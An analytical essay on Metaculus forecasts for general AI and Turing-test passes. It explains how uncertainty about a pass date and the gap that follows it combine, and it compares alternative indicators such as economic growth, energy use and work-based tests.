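| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by 14 months. It would probably have moved later even if forecasters had learnt nothing about Turing tests, though they may have decided that the Turing criterion was harder than they had thought.

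In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of weakly general AI at 25 per cent by 9 January 2026, 50 per cent by 19 April 2027 and 75 per cent by 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about a third of the total fell before 20 June 2026, when the question was still open. Without other news, forecasters should have discarded that third and scaled up the rest, which would have moved the median to about spring 2029. The actual median was June 2028, so other news must have led forecasters to expect weakly general AI sooner, on balance, unless many of them had not updated their forecasts.

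The general AI question helps narrow down why the date for weakly general AI moved eight months later from October 2025 to June 2026. Over the same period, the date for general AI moved about four months earlier. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI progress, both dates should have moved later. The same is true if they had come to think adversarial tests were harder to pass, because the general AI question includes the more demanding adversarial test.

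A growing suspicion that nobody would hold the test soon fits the pattern better. A two-year wait for an organiser matters a lot for a date in 2027 but little for one in 2033, because somebody will probably have held a trial by then. Removing the probability assigned to dates that had since passed has a similar effect, because the forecast with the nearer date had assigned much more probability to them. Both explanations could be true, and the medians alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

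By October 2026, the drift toward later dates had mostly reversed. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved nearly ten months earlier in four months, and the date for general AI moved 27 months earlier. Nobody had published a long adversarial test in the meantime, so forecasters were more likely responding to general progress in AI than to evidence about what the test requires.

Forecasters' own explanations are not much help. Metaculus users can propose factors that would change a question's date and vote on them. In October 2025, none of the five factors listed for the question on weakly general AI mentioned a Turing test. The most popular was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which users thought would make the date earlier, whereas Samotsvety had expected trouble over Taiwan to make AGI by 2030 less likely. The second most popular was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

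### From a pass date to an impact date

A forecast of the pass can be turned into a forecast of the transformation by adding the gap, which may be negative:

impact date = pass date + gap.

Both terms are uncertain. The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically falls from its average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation. If the pass date and the gap are independent, with standard deviations σ_P and σ_G, the standard deviation of the impact date is

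σ_I = √(σ_P² + σ_G²).

Once a machine passes, the pass date is known and only the uncertainty about the gap remains.

| Standard deviation of the pass date | Standard deviation of the gap | Uncertainty about impact before the pass | Uncertainty after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | 3.2 years | 1 year |

Suppose a forecaster expects a machine to pass in 2030 and the transformation to follow four years later, with the uncertainties in the first row. The transformation then has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 2029 and 2039. If a machine passes in 2028, that range becomes 2028 to 2036. Learning the exact pass date has shortened the range only from ten years to eight. With the second row's uncertainties, the same news would shorten it from more than six years to two.

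Better estimates of when an AI will pass the adversarial Turing test do little to help forecasters predict when transformative AI will arrive, unless they also understand the gap between the two events, whichever comes first.

The pass date and the gap may not be independent. If the transformation depends on how quickly companies reorganise rather than on when someone builds a convincing imitator, a later pass means a shorter gap. With the figures in the first row, a correlation of −0.75 between the pass date and the gap would make the pass useless as evidence about the impact date, because the uncertainty would be about 2.6 years both before and after the pass.

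The calculation also assumes that a pass is recorded as soon as machines are able to pass. Suppose the ability comes a predictable time before the transformation, as in the second row, but the wait for a trial varies with a standard deviation of two years. If all three quantities are independent and normally distributed, learning the date of the recorded pass leaves an uncertainty of 1.9 years about the date of the transformation, instead of one year. Irregular trials can therefore nearly double the uncertainty even where the test works best.

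A forecasting question may also never be answered if the contest it depends on stops running. In September 2021, two years after the last Loebner contest, Metaculus opened a question on when a program would win the silver medal. Five people made forecasts, and their median date was in 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous about a month after opening it.

### What forecasters expect to follow a pass

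The only forecast of anything directly resembling the gap between a pass and the transformation comes from the Metaculus question on the time between a silver-level pass and AGI. In October 2025, its 41 forecasters had a median of 1.3 years, with the middle half of their distribution between about one and two and a half years. If the gap were that predictable, the second row of the table would be roughly right and the test would be an excellent indicator.

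Forecasts on the larger Metaculus questions implied a much longer interval at the same time. Weakly general AI requires a silver-level pass, so the pass cannot come later. Forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033, more than five and a half years later. By October 2026, the interval had shrunk to just over three years. Different definitions of AGI may explain some of the discrepancy, but an estimate that varies this much between questions on the same website is not a firm basis for dating anything else. These intervals also all end with AGI, so a forecaster interested in economic effects would have to add the time AGI takes to change the economy.

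In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for growth in world output five years after AGI was 7.4 per cent a year, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 3.4 to 11.6 per cent. The median is more than twice the usual rate but a quarter of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Another group of Metaculus forecasters expected 39.7 per cent of the US population to be employed five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 per cent in recent years.

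On those numbers, about a third of American jobs would disappear while the world economy grew at a rate that China sustained for decades. A transformation defined by explosive growth would then come more than five years after AGI, if at all, while one defined by job losses might come much sooner. Only 35 people answered the question about growth and 28 the one about employment, so neither forecast deserves much weight. They do show that someone can believe AGI is near without expecting explosive growth soon afterwards.

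### Other things to forecast

Forecasters could predict the transformation itself instead of a Turing test result, using measures such as growth in output or world energy use. Figures for both are published every year, so a forecaster can check whether the trend is moving in the expected direction long before it reaches a threshold. A Turing test question gives almost no feedback until it resolves. Economic figures are a late indicator, though, since AI could become very capable, or very dangerous, before companies have reorganised around it.

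The difference between the two economic forecasts would also be informative. If a forecaster thought a jump in energy use was much more likely than a jump in output, the difference might represent cases in which AI controlled enormous resources without making people richer, or it might mean only that the forecaster expected wasteful data centres.

Other proposals keep a judge but change the task. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, has proposed a "Turing-AGI test" in which a judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled professional. Both use a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The work might involve training as a call-centre operator, then taking calls and responding to feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional. In AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser's "Strong Turing Test", the judge compares answers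 from a human and a machine and picks the better one instead of the more human one.

| Target | What it measures | How it could mislead | How clearly it resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Ability to pass as human with expert judges | Harmless tells can delay a pass | Clearly, if somebody holds a trial |
| World output grows by 30% in a year | Economic effect | It comes late, and a recovery from a slump can look like growth | Fairly clearly, after revisions |
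| World energy use exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | Physical scale of the change | AI could transform science without using that much energy | Fairly clearly |
| METR's time horizons | Length of task that AI can complete | The tasks are narrower than most jobs, and long horizons are hard to measure | Well for short tasks, poorly for long ones |
| Ng's Turing-AGI test | Ability to learn and do remote work | The judge may choose unusual jobs | Clearly, if somebody pays for it |
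| Schrittwieser's Strong Turing Test | Quality of answers | Judges may prefer fluent answers to correct ones | Clearly, once organisers fix the questions and judges |

Both of the new tests remove the penalty for being better than a person. An instant and accurate answer on Portuguese tax would expose a machine in Barnett's test but help it to win Schrittwieser's. Ng's test also covers abilities that a conversation leaves out, such as learning a job and doing it for days. But even a test of several days might not reveal a rare, disastrous mistake, and someone has to organise it, as with the original test.

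One Metaculus question comes close to a test of work. It is whether, before 2030, an AI told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000, will succeed. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave this a 12 per cent chance and a pass in the Long Bet an 85 per cent chance. Only 62 people had answered the business question, and success also depends on someone being willing to risk $100,000. Still, the gap suggests that many forecasters expected machines to talk like people for two hours well before they could run a profitable business unaided. For those forecasters, a pass would have been weak evidence that such businesses were close.

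A company's announcement of AGI would be much easier to date than any of these, but it would measure little more than marketing. *Forecasting AGI* warns that OpenAI might announce AGI to generate hype, so even a correctly priced market on an announcement could overstate the chance that the company had achieved AGI. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The question resolved to "no" quickly and without dispute, but the result gave forecasters almost no information about what GPT-5 could do.

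Forecasters who already follow the Turing test could check how much its result would change their other forecasts by making two conditional estimates. For example, they might estimate the chance that world output grows by more than 10 per cent in some year before 2040, first supposing that a machine passes a long adversarial test by 2030, then supposing that experts still identify every machine tested that year. Answers of 40 and 10 per cent would mean that the test result matters a great deal to their growth forecast. If the answers were 25 and 24 per cent, forecasters could ignore the test and forecast growth directly.
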